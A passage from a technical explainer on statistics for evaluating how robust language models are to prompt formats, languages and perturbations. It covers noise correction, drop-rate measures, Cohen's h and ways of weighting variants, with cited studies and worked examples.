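| 500 items | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 items | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Adding items shrinks the false spread slowly, since ten times as many items divide it by only about three, while adding variants increases it. Noise also inflates the standard deviation across variants, but the standard deviation doesn't tend to rise as the tester adds variants. Here it stays near 5 points with either 10 variants or 50.

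The coin-toss model tends to overestimate noise, because real tests usually give the language model the same items under every variant. If each variant had its own random selection of items, some selections would be easier than others by luck, and those differences would add to the spread. When all variants share the same items, an easy selection raises every variant's score equally.

The other habit is deterministic decoding. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how freely the software samples from those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. If a change of format doesn't affect the model's answers, the two columns of the score table are identical and their spread is zero. This removes all the false spread from the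 table, and any spread that remains must come from the change of format.

The remaining spread is real for those items, but it need not hold for others. Suppose a model is nearly undecided between two answers on all 100 questions, so that any edit makes some answers right and others wrong. Its answers would be identical if the tester repeated the run, yet its spread over ten variants could still be about 15 points. With 10,000 such questions the spread would be about 1.5 points, because the changes largely cancel, and none of the variants is better in general. Deterministic decoding removes random variation in the answers, but the results still depend on which questions were chosen.

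Temperature zero is also not perfectly deterministic in practice, because small differences in how a server processes requests can change which token is most probable. A tester can measure how much this matters by sending the same prompt twice.

### Identical prompts as a control

Judge models, which read two responses and pick the better one, change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of that change comes from the wording and how much would have happened anyway on a second call with the same instructions. They collected over a million verdicts from six judges on three benchmarks.

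The simplest way to measure the effect of wording is to record how often the judge picks each response under each prompt, and compute how much these frequencies vary between prompts. With few calls per prompt, this overstates the effect for the same reason that a coin tossed twice can come up heads twice. Feng and colleagues work out the excess exactly. For right-or-wrong scores with V variants and R calls per item and variant, the corresponding formula is

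expected excess in within-item variance = (V − 1) ÷ (2 × V × R) × D

where D is the chance that two calls with the same prompt give different results. For the coin-tossing model, D is 0.5. With ten variants and one call each, the measured within-item variance will be about 0.225, although the variants do nothing. Two calls halve the excess to about 0.11, and eight calls bring it down to about 0.03.

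The tester can also use the formula to correct for noise, by estimating D from the repeated calls and subtracting the excess. Suppose the frequencies vary between variants with an average variance of 0.12, over ten variants and two calls, and the two calls disagree in 40% of cells. The excess is 9 ÷ 40 × 0.4, or 0.09, so noise accounts for three quarters of the measured variance and the variants account for the remaining 0.03. A tester with a single call per cell can't estimate D, and so can't make this correction.

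Feng and colleagues checked their method with a control in which differently labeled prompts were byte-identical, so the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two calls for each combination of prompt and response order, the uncorrected estimate for the judge Qwen was 0.0406 and the corrected estimate was −0.0053. A variance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a zero variance sometimes will be. As the number of calls rose to four and eight, the uncorrected estimate shrank and the corrected one stayed near zero, as the formula predicts.

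The correction can change which model looks more sensitive to wording. On 50 items with six prompts and four calls, the uncorrected estimates were 0.0251 for Qwen3.6 and 0.0193 for Gemma-3, and the corrected estimates were 0.0052 and 0.0177. Inconsistency between calls accounted for most of Qwen3.6's apparent sensitivity but little of Gemma-3's.

This control requires no theory and works on any benchmark. A tester with ten variants can also run the reference version ten times, label the runs as if they were ten variants, and compute their spread. If the spread is 6 points for these sham variants and 8 for the real ones, the formats have had little effect. If it is 40 for the real ones, the formats' effect is clear without a formula.

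### Why temperature zero changes the measurement

Feng and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated calls changes the effect the tester wants to measure. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, and the corrected effect of the prompt rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate was 0.0546 at both temperatures because the drop in noise happened to offset the rise in the corrected effect.

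Suppose, for example, that there are two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right under the first wording and always wrong under the second, and the difference grows from 20 points to 100. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 80%, both become 100% and the difference vanishes.

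A spread measured at temperature zero therefore describes the model only at that temperature. If a company's customers use the model at temperature 1, the test should run at temperature 1 with repeated calls. A measure based on single calls can even show the opposite of the real trend. For the same Qwen verdicts, a gap computed like the PromptSensiScore fell from 0.32 to 0.10 as the temperature dropped, which suggests growing robustness, but the effect of wording, corrected for noise, grew. Zhuo and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their scores contain little of this noise, but anyone who applies the measure to sampled answers should correct for it first.

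### Measuring spread fairly

As with all-variants accuracy, two spreads are comparable only if they use the same number of variants, and preferably the same variants and items. If the numbers differ, the tester can again average the spread over random subsets of the smaller size, or compare standard deviations instead.

Each cell needs at least two calls unless the model is deterministic in the setting of interest. Repeats are often a better use of money than they look. Feng and colleagues show that, for a fixed set of items and prompts, the smallest prompt effect their test can detect is proportional to

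1 ÷ (R × √(N × K))

with N items, K prompts and R calls, provided R is at least two. Going from two calls to four halves the smallest detectable effect. Doubling the items instead costs the same and reduces it by only 29%. But more calls on the same items say nothing about new items, so a small benchmark remains small.

With little extra work, the tester can also correct for luck in the highest and lowest scores by picking the best and worst variants on one half of the items and measuring the gap between them on the other half. If the differences were pure noise, the expected gap on the second half would be zero. This estimate tends to be too low, because the chosen variants may not be the true extremes. Sclar and colleagues apply part of the same idea when they rescore their chosen formats.

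### Intervals for differences and for spreads

When two variants share the same items, an interval for the difference between them should use the pairing. In an invented example with 500 items, a model gets 330 right under both variants, 40 only under A, 20 only under B, and 110 under neither. Its accuracy is 74% under A and 70% under B. Treating the results as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.6 to 9.6 points, which includes zero. But the 440 items with the same result under both variants provide no evidence about which variant is better. A paired interval uses the 60 items whose results differ and runs from about 1 to 7 points. Sclar and colleagues used a paired test, the McNemar test, to compare models on the same questions.

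Pairing also works for spreads. Seleznyov and colleagues tested whether various remedies reduce sensitivity to format. For each of 52 tasks, they computed a model's spread over ten formats with and without the remedy, then tested whether the average difference was zero. Calibrating the model's answer probabilities significantly reduced the spread in six of eight models. Fine-tuning on varied formats did so in only one, although it raised accuracy a good deal. Because both spreads in each pair come from the same task and the same number of formats, much of the inflation from taking a maximum and a minimum cancels in the difference.

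An interval for a single spread is easier to misread, because it will usually lie above zero even if the variants have no effect. A spread can't be negative, and with noisy scores it is almost never exactly zero. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports intervals of 5.0 to 12.0 points for Phi-4-mini on SST-2 and 44.8 to 54.6 for Mistral-7B. These are good evidence that the two models differ, but the lower bound of 5.0 alone would be weak evidence that Phi-4-mini is sensitive to form. The sham variants described above would be a better test of that.

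Testers usually compute such intervals by the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, with replacement, and recompute the measure. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval's meaning depends on what they resample. Resampling items, each with all its results, shows how much the measure might change with other questions of the same kind. Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks 10,000 times, so their intervals show how much the averages depend on the choice of benchmarks but leave out variation between runs.

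The comparison of Qwen3.6 and Gemma-3 shows that the conclusion can depend on whether the items are treated as fixed or as a sample. The corrected difference in sensitivity was −0.0125. With the 50 items held fixed and only the randomness of calls included, the interval runs from −0.0207 to −0.0044 and excludes zero. When the items are also treated as a sample, it runs from −0.0256 to 0.0005 and just includes zero. Gemma-3 was very probably the more sensitive judge on those 50 items, but it is somewhat less certain that it would be on similar items.

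Resampling variants estimates what other formats from the same source would have given. It suits formats drawn at random from a defined set, such as FormatSpread's. It makes little sense for six languages that the tester picked by hand, since they are not a random sample. It also works badly for the spread. With ten variants, a bootstrap sample contains both the best and the worst only 41% of the time, so most samples have a smaller spread than the original and none can have a larger one. Resampling works much better for the standard deviation and the within-item variance. If the variants are a random sample, the tester should resample rows and columns together and give an interval for one of these two measures. Otherwise, the tester should keep the set of variants fixed and list it next to the spread.

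## Drops from a reference version and how they are normalised

A drop measures how far the score falls from its value on a reference version. Unlike a spread, which treats all variants alike, a drop only makes sense if one version can reasonably be considered the original.

For an encoding, plain text is the natural reference, because the tester encoded it and can decode it again. For a translation, the natural reference is the language in which the question was written, which is usually, but not always, English. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write questions of local interest in 31 languages, then had the non-English ones translated into English. Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model, scored about 6 points higher on the questions in their original languages than on the English translations. Taking English as the reference would make this loss under translation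 appear as a gain.

No prompt format is the original, so the tester has to choose one as the reference, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a model scores 60, 68, 70, 72 and 80% under five formats. The table compares each possible reference with the average of the other four.

| Reference | Drop | Drop as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best format (80%) | 12.5 points | 15.6% |
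| Customary format (70%) | 0 points | 0% |
| Worst format (60%) | −12.5 points | −20.8% |

If the best format is the reference for a given model, no drop can be negative, and the drop to the worst format equals the spread. The best score is partly luck, which inflates the drop. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark since renamed PromptRobust, perturbed only the three best-performing prompts of each type, which may have made its drops somewhat too large.

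The customary format is a better reference if published scores use it, because the drop then shows how far off those scores are for people who use other formats. A report that chooses it for this reason should say so. If no format is customary, the spread and the worst-variant accuracy describe the results without treating any one format as the reference.

### Five measures of one loss

Write r for the reference score, p for the perturbed score and c for the score that random guessing would get, all as fractions. Then:

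- *absolute drop* = r − p
- *performance drop rate* = (r − p) ÷ r
- *chance-corrected drop* = (r − p) ÷ (r − c)
- *ratio of error rates* = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − r)
- *Cohen's h* = 2 × arcsin √r − 2 × arcsin √p, with angles in radians

One model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 40% to 30%. The chance-corrected values assume four options per question, so c is 0.25.

| | 90% → 80% | 40% → 30% |
|---|---|---|
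| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Performance drop rate | 11% | 25% |
| Chance-corrected drop | 15% | 67% |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Cohen's h | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The weaker model's loss is more than twice the stronger model's when measured by drop rate, but the stronger model's loss is larger when measured by Cohen's h or the ratio of error rates. The formulas are all valid because they measure different things. Both models give ten more wrong answers per hundred questions, which doubles the stronger model's errors and lowers the weaker model's score by a quarter.

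The chance correction assumes that a model can answer some questions and guesses the rest at random. The share it can answer is then (score − c) ÷ (1 − c), where c is the chance score. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, uses this formula to compare tasks with different numbers of options. On four-option questions, when the score falls from 40% to 30%, this share falls from 20% to 6.7%, a corrected drop of two thirds. The assumption is crude, since models can also rule out some options or favour a plausible wrong one. The corrected drop is also unstable when the reference score is close to chance, and exceeds 100% when the perturbed score falls below chance.

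Ignoring chance can make a drop look smaller than it is. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test with five options per question. They range from 20% in Punjabi to 74% in Portuguese and Polish. With Portuguese as the reference, the drop rate is 73%, so GPT-4o appears to keep about a quarter of its performance in Punjabi. But random guessing would also score 20% on average, so the chance-corrected drop is 100%.

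The ratio of error rates is most useful for very accurate models. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99% is a drop rate of less than 1%, but ten times as many errors. The ratio is undefined when the reference score is perfect.

Cohen's h measures how easy a difference is to detect. The random error in a measured accuracy is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%, so a ten-point difference is easier to detect near either end of the scale. The arcsine transformation compensates by stretching the ends, so that a transformed accuracy measured on n items has a standard error of about 1/√n almost anywhere on the scale.

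ImageNet-C's relative corruption error divides the rise in a network's error from clean to corrupted pictures by AlexNet's rise on the same pictures. It therefore measures a model's drop relative to another model's drop rather than to its own reference score.

When reference scores are nearly equal, the choice of formula hardly matters. The 25 models that Du and colleagues tested all scored between 87.1% and 91.4% in English and lost 3.5 points on average in other languages (95% interval 3.0 to 4.0). A loss of that size is a drop rate of about 4% from any score in that range. Points and rates are also easy to confuse when reference scores are near 100%. Peter and colleagues describe GPT-5's fall from English to French, before their corrections, as a 17.6% loss, but the fall is 17.6 points and the drop rate is 18.0%. The confusion makes little difference there, but for a fall from 40% to 30%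 it would mean reporting a drop rate of 25% as 10%.

### PromptRobust and the performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate in 2023 to compare results across nine models and 13 datasets with very different reference scores. The tasks included sentiment analysis, translation and maths. They used seven automatic attacks, which insert typos, swap words for near-synonyms or append irrelevant text, and kept the changes that lowered the model's score most. Word swaps caused the largest average drop rate, which they report as 33% in one place and 39% in another. The models are now obsolete, but *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) still uses the same formula, applying it to programming problems and calling it relative degradation.

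The drop rate can't exceed 100%, because a model can't lose more than its whole score, but it has no lower limit. This makes averages of drop rates unreliable. Zhu and colleagues took word swaps tuned against one model, T5-large, and tried them on another, Vicuna. Vicuna's average drop rate was −139%, which would mean its scores more than doubled, and the standard deviation was 567 percentage points.

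Suppose a model loses 30% of its score on each of twelve datasets, but its score on a thirteenth rises from 2% to 40%, perhaps because the old prompt caused scoring errors. The drop rate on the thirteenth is 1 − 40/2, or −1,900%, and the average drop rate over all 13 datasets is −118%. A reader would conclude that the perturbation helps, although it lowered the score on twelve of the thirteen datasets. The average absolute drop is much less sensitive to a reference score near zero. Alternatively, the tester can average the reference scores and the perturbed scores separately, then calculate a single drop rate from the two averages.

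Some composite scores use the absolute value of the drop rate. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) computes drop rates for ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording a model reproduces, and adds a tenth of the absolute value to an overall risk score. A 30% improvement therefore raises the score as much as a 30% loss. This is defensible as a measure of instability, but the paper also uses the total to summarise robustness, and a reader could easily interpret a high value as a loss of quality.

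### IBM's objections

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM (2024) raise three objections to the drop rate. It is undefined when the reference score is zero and the perturbed score is not. It is asymmetric, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. If evaluators skip the undefined cases, the average over the rest is biased.

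How much each objection matters depends on whether the rate is computed over a whole dataset or for each item. Zhu and colleagues add up the scores over the dataset before dividing, so their rate is undefined only if the model gets nothing right. The asymmetry is the main problem there, as with Vicuna. Ackerman and colleagues compute the rate for each item, comparing the score on the original question with the average score on its variants. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) also computes it for each item. With right-or-wrong scoring, this rate is undefined for every item that the model got wrong on the original question but right on some variant.

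Model X from the first section shows the bias. It scores 75% under each of its four variants, so its drop from any reference is zero. Suppose the rate is computed item by item with variant A as the reference. Item 1 is wrong under A and right under B, C and D, so its rate is undefined and the evaluator skips it. Items 2, 3 and 4 are right under A and wrong under one of the other three, so each has a rate of 33%. The average is therefore 33%, even though the model's accuracy is the same under every variant. With right-or-wrong scores, the item-level rate can't be negative, because the only items that can improve are the ones the evaluator skips.

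### The comparison with Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead. It is defined for every pair of scores, and swapping the two scores changes only its sign. They subtract the reference value from the perturbed one, so that losses are negative, and divide by π, so that the result runs from −1 to 1. They label effects by size using conventional statistical thresholds, which on this scale are about 0.06 for "small", 0.16 for "medium" and 0.25 for "large".

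They tested seven models, since superseded, on three datasets: PopQA, which asks for facts about people, books and countries; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; and a set of statements that may be abusive towards a social group. The variants contained changes of capitals, missing punctuation, typos and paraphrases, and for BoolQ also an irrelevant extra passage. They computed h for each item and averaged it twice, once with its sign and once as an absolute value. Five of the 21 combinations of model and dataset:

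| | Accuracy, original → variants | Average h | Average absolute h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 70B, PopQA | 37% → 33% | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Llama3-Instruct 70B, BoolQ | 89% → 87% | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Granite-Chat 13B, abuse | 71% → 67% | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B, abuse | 81% → 78% | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5-XXL 11B, PopQA | 13% → 13% | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The absolute values are much larger than the signed ones because gains and losses on individual items mostly cancel in the signed average. A drop rate that counts only losses would not show this cancellation. Signed and absolute values can also rank types of change differently. On PopQA, Llama3's accuracy was 34% under paraphrases and 32% under superficial changes, so paraphrases lowered it less, and only the absolute h was larger for paraphrases. Ackerman and colleagues nevertheless write that paraphrases lower Llama3's performance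 more than superficial changes on all three datasets.

Ackerman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.995 between h and the drop rate for items that the model gets right in the original. This is weaker evidence that the measures agree than it appears, because for those items both depend only on the average score over the variants. The correlation therefore follows from the formulas and would be the same for any model.

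### What Cohen's h leaves unsolved

Averaging h over items usually gives nearly the same result as the plain change in accuracy. With one variant per item, both scores are 0 or 1, and the normalised h is −1, 0 or 1. Its average is then exactly the change in accuracy, and its average absolute value is the share of items whose correctness changed. With several variants, the match is close but not exact. In 20 of the 21 combinations, the average h is within 0.02 of the change in accuracy. The 0.28 and 0.21 in the worked example come from applying h to whole-test accuracies, so a report has to specify whether h was computed per item or for the whole test.

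Averaging over several variants also biases h slightly. For Model X with A as the reference, h is +1 on item 1 and −0.39 on each of the others, so it averages −0.04 even though accuracy is constant. This happens because an original scores either 0 or 1, while an average over variants can fall in between, where the arcsine distorts it. This bias may explain part of Llama2-Chat's −0.07 on the abuse dataset, the only signed effect large enough to count as "small", since accuracy there fell by only 3 points.

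Cohen's h doesn't correct for guessing either. On four-option questions, a fall from 25% to 15% gives an unnormalised h of 0.25 and a fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.20, even though a model with no knowledge would score 25%. Its thresholds also classify the statistical size of a drop without measuring harm. The fall from 99.9% to 99% has an h of 0.14, which is "very small" on the conventional scale, but a pharmacy would not consider a tenfold increase in its chatbot's mistakes very small.

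Random variation inflates the absolute value of h, as it does the spread. With a single variant, the coin-tossing model described earlier would have an average absolute h of 0.5. Ackerman and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which avoids most of this but has the side effects described in the previous section. Like the drop rate, h depends on a reference version, and no formula can correct for a badly chosen one.

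### Scores as a percentage of English

Multilingual results are often reported as a percentage of the same model's English score, which is 100% minus the drop rate with English as the reference. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba on a translated version of MMLU. Its Yoruba accuracy would be 78.3% if the English score were 90%, and 69.6% if it were 80%.

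The percentage has two moving parts, so it can rise because English got worse. Here are three invented versions of a model:

| | English | Swahili | Swahili as a percentage of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Version 2 | 80% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Version 3 | 96% | 75% | 78% |

Version 2 is the worst of the three in both languages but has the highest percentage, so a Swahili speaker choosing by the last column would pick it. Version 3 has the lowest percentage, although it is the best in both languages. A model that guesses in every language would score about 100% on this measure.

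Gaps in points share part of this weakness. In *MultiLoKo*, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct had a gap of only 8 points between its best and worst language, but its average score was 2.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a gap of 35 points and averaged 34.4%. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore advise reading the gap together with the average.

Relative gains have the same problem in reverse, because a low starting accuracy makes a large relative gain easy. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on English maths problems and divided the relative gain in other languages by the relative gain in English. A maths-specialised Qwen model scored 2.12 on this index and an instruction-tuned one scored 1.23, but the instruction-tuned model was more accurate after training. Its average accuracy over eleven languages rose from 22.5%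 to 23.5%, while the maths-specialised model's rose from 12.3% to 19.4%. Yang and colleagues use the index only alongside absolute accuracy.

### Publishing both scores with the ratio

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, a benchmark of seven models that control a simulated robot arm, recommend publishing the clean and the perturbed success rate under the same protocol, and adding the ratio of the two as a complement. They print the difference as well:

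| | Clean | Perturbed | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | −34.32 | 64.62% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | −35.67 | 62.06% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | −45.33 | 52.29% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | −39.32 | 50.23% |

UniVLA loses 6 points less than AVA-VLA but keeps a smaller share of its clean score. UniVLA would therefore look more robust in a paper that printed only the change, and AVA-VLA would look more robust in one that printed only the ratio. From the first two columns, a reader can see that AVA-VLA succeeds more often in both conditions, and can compute any of the five measures above. The same advice applies unchanged to language models wherever a reference version exists, and following it requires one extra column.

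The reference score needs more test runs than it usually gets, because an error in it affects every ratio. Chen and colleagues ran 13,200 perturbed episodes per model but only 200 clean ones. With only 200 episodes, UniVLA's clean rate of 79% could easily be off by three points. If its true clean rate were 76%, its ratio would be 52.2%, level with AVA-VLA's.

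## Weighting variants and ranking models

The perturbed success rate that Chen and colleagues print for each robot controller is an average over 22 perturbations. Ten of these affect the robot's vision and only two its surroundings, so vision makes up 45% of the score and the surroundings 9%. Chen and colleagues point this out, and note that a robot with frequent communication delays might need a different mix. Every average over variants has such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately:

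weighted average = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(V) × a(V)

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. In a plain average each variant has a weight of 1/V, so a family's weight is its share of the variants, and a tester who writes more variants of one kind gives that kind more weight. Here is an invented test with eight typo variants and two encodings:

| | Each typo variant | Each encoding | Average of the ten variants | Average of the two family averages |
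|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 70% |
| Model B | 76% | 70% | 74.8% | 73% |

Model A leads if every variant has equal weight, but Model B leads if every family does. With five typo variants instead of eight, the same two models would tie at 74.3% when averaged over all variants, and with four, B would lead.

### Equal weights and weights from real use

Weighting variants equally is easy to describe and reproduce. It is also the right choice when the variants are a random sample from a defined set, like the formats that FormatSpread draws, because then nobody decided how many of each kind to include. But most collections of perturbations are not sampled this way, and the number of variants in a family mostly reflects how easy they were to write.

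Giving each family equal weight removes this effect. Romanou and colleagues do this when they summarise results on maths and programming problems. They average each model's results within each of three groups of perturbations, then average those three figures. But the tester still has to decide what counts as a family. If the tester splits typos into missing, doubled and swapped letters, the example has four families, typos carry three quarters of the weight, and Model A leads again by 75.0% to 74.5%. Single variants in small families also have a large influence on the overall score. With two families, each encoding has a weight of 25% and each typo variant 6.25%, so a scoring bug in one encoding distorts the overall score four times as much as the same bug in one typo variant.

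A tester can instead weight each form by how often it occurs in real use. The average then estimates the accuracy users get. If 2% of a company's messages arrive in code and the rest contain typos, Model A scores 79.6% and Model B 75.9%, and the company should probably choose A. These weights require a log of real messages and differ between products, so they are better suited to a company choosing a model than to a public benchmark. They can also perpetuate a weakness. Customers who get bad answers in Swahili may switch to English or leave, and Swahili will then get a low weight. Rare forms get almost no weight, even if a mistake in them would be dangerous. Multiplying each frequency by the harm an error would cause would fix that, but the tester would have to defend the harm estimates.

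### Redundant variants

Eight kinds of typo may all test the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this redundancy for image corruptions. To compare two corruptions, they train three copies of the same network: one on clean pictures only, one on clean pictures and the first corruption, and one on clean pictures and the second. A network's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one also improves robustness to the other.

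Suppose training on corruption 2 raises robustness to corruption 2 by 0.30, and training on corruption 1 raises it by 0.15. For robustness to corruption 1, training on corruption 1 adds 0.40 and training on corruption 2 adds 0.10. The *corruption overlapping score* averages the two ratios and replaces a negative result with zero:

overlap = ½ × (0.15 ÷ 0.30 + 0.10 ÷ 0.40) = 0.375

A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself, and two corruptions with nothing in common have an overlap of 0.

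In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped a good deal. Laugros and colleagues put the eight corruptions that overlapped most in one group and the other seven in another, and compared a standard network with networks trained to resist corruption. Three of these networks are shown here, with corruption errors, so lower is better:

| | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven |
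|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

All three methods helped more with the first group. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance of the benchmark that the methods' designers used as a reference. That is plausible, but noise and blur may also be easier to train against. Whatever the reason, the ranking depends on the weights. ANT beats AugMix on the first group and loses to it on the second, so AugMix leads only if the seven corruptions in the second group carry more than two thirds of the weight, and in ImageNet-C they carry 47%.

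Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a new corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. A tester could also keep every variant and turn the scores into weights, by making each variant's weight proportional to

1 ÷ (sum of its overlaps with all variants, including itself)

If the eight typo variants overlap completely with one another, the two encodings do too, and the two groups don't overlap, each typo variant gets a weight of 1/8 and each encoding 1/2. The two groups then count equally, as they do with family weights, but nobody has to define the families. If each pair of typo variants overlaps only by half, each variant gets 1/4.5, and the typo variants together get 64% of the total weight.

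The method requires a lot of computation. The scores for ImageNet-C took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor, even with only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Repeating this for language models would mean fine-tuning a copy of a model for each perturbation. A substitute that takes less computation is to check whether models that do well on one variant also do well on another, but this requires results from many different models.

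*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposes *Nash averaging*, which handles redundancy without measuring overlap. It treats the score table as a game in which one player picks a mix of models to get a high score and the other picks a mix of variants to get a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix, and the second player's mix supplies the weights. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Adding a copy of a variant gives neither player a new option, so the original and the copy share the old weight.

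In the example with Models A and B, the second player picks the encodings, because both models do worse on them, and the first player picks B. The encodings get all the weight, and B leads by 70% to 60%. Adding another hundred typo variants would not change this result, but the eight existing ones also get no weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns more generally that the method may assess models on just a few of many available tasks, and that a method unaffected by copies gives the user no way to make an important task count more.

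The result can also depend on the units of the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari games, most of them programs, and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 because the games count points differently. A human player tied with the best programs. They take this as a sign that the collection favours games that suit programs. Rescaling the scores of Models A and B in the same way gives the better model 1 and the other 0 under every variant. The equilibrium then puts half the weight on typos and half on encodings, and the models tie.

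Balduzzi and colleagues list further limits. The weights depend on which models are in the table, a small change in the scores can change the equilibrium abruptly, and the second player's hostile choice of variants may not suit the purpose. The dependence on the models is the most serious limit for a robustness report, because adding a model can change every other model's score.

### Weights for languages

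Research on fairness across languages offers a ready-made set of weights. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) defines a global metric that multiplies a technology's utility in each language by the demand for it. Utility is performance divided by the best possible performance. Demand depends on the number of speakers n and an exponent τ:

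weight of a language = n^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Setting τ = 1 gives every speaker equal weight, and setting τ = 0 gives every language equal weight. The example below uses three invented languages with 800, 150 and 50 million speakers.

| | 800 million | 150 million | 50 million | Equal weights | Speaker weights | Worst language | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
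| Model C | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 85.0% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Model D | 84% | 78% | 72% | 78% | 82.5% | 72% | 0.03 |

Model C leads with speaker weights and Model D with equal weights. The order switches at a τ of about 0.67, so a tester who prefers an intermediate weighting still has to choose a τ that favors one model or the other.

A speaker-weighted score reflects accuracy for the average person served, provided people use the model in the language they are counted under. Many people speak several languages, and a bilingual user may never type in the smaller one. Speaker weights also let a developer neglect small languages with little effect on the score. If Model C's accuracy in the smallest language fell from 50% to zero, its speaker-weighted score would drop by only 2.5 points.

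Equal weights count every language in the test equally, but languages outside the test get no weight. The equal-demand version of the global metric covers about 6,500 languages, far more than any benchmark. The languages that developers serve are not a representative sample of those 6,500. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compares the number of language models for each language with its number of speakers. The languages with over a million speakers and unusually few models are mostly spoken in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while those with unusually many are overwhelmingly European. A benchmark with the same bias would give European languages most of the weight even if it weighted each language equally.

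The score in the worst language is the lowest that any user gets, but like any minimum it depends heavily on which languages the tester included and on the quality of a single translation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality as half the average absolute difference between two languages' scores, divided by the average score, with each language also paired with itself. It is 0 if all languages have the same score and approaches 1 if only one of many languages has a nonzero score. Like spread, it is perfect for a model that fails equally in every language, and it gets worse if a model improves only in its best language.

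*GlobalBench* (2023) reports the speaker-weighted average, the equally weighted average and the Gini coefficient, and *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the same measures to Indian languages. Reporting both averages is sensible because readers have much less reason to worry about the weights when the two agree.

### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every variant and better under at least one. No choice of weights can then put it behind. The difference between the two weighted averages is

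w(1) × [a_A(1) − a_B(1)] + … + w(V) × [a_A(V) − a_B(V)]

If A dominates B, it does at least as well on every variant, so its weighted average is at least as high under any nonnegative weights. It is strictly higher unless all the variants on which A is better have zero weight. Conversely, if A's weighted average is at least as high as B's under every weighting, A must do at least as well on every variant, because a weighting can put all the weight on one variant. If neither model dominates, their ranking depends on the weights. Spread and the Gini coefficient can rank a dominating model lower because neither is a weighted average.

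In the zero-shot results of Romanou and colleagues, where prompts contain no worked examples, Qwen3 32B scores higher than Qwen3 4B under all 15 perturbations, averaged over six benchmarks. It also beats Qwen3 8B under 14 of them, but when spaces pad the prompt it scores 76.1% and the 8B model scores 78.5%, so it doesn't dominate the 8B model. An exception like this is likely when there are many variants, so a report that only checked for dominance would leave most pairs of models unranked.

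### The range of weights under which each model leads

When neither model dominates, a report can state which weights favour which model. In the first example, if typos have a weight of t and encodings 1 − t, Model A's lead is

4t − 10(1 − t) = 14t − 10 points

Model A therefore leads if typos carry more than 71.4% of the weight, and B leads if they carry less. A reader who expects mostly typos can pick A without accepting anyone else's weights.

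Qwen3 8B beats the 32B model only if padding with spaces gets at least 48% of the weight, even when all the remaining weight goes to the perturbation on which the 8B model trails least. Hardly anyone would defend such a weighting, so the 32B model's higher ranking holds for practical purposes.

The same calculation works with more than two families. Averaging the published accuracies within each group of perturbations gives:

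| Accuracy (%) | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.9 | 56.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |

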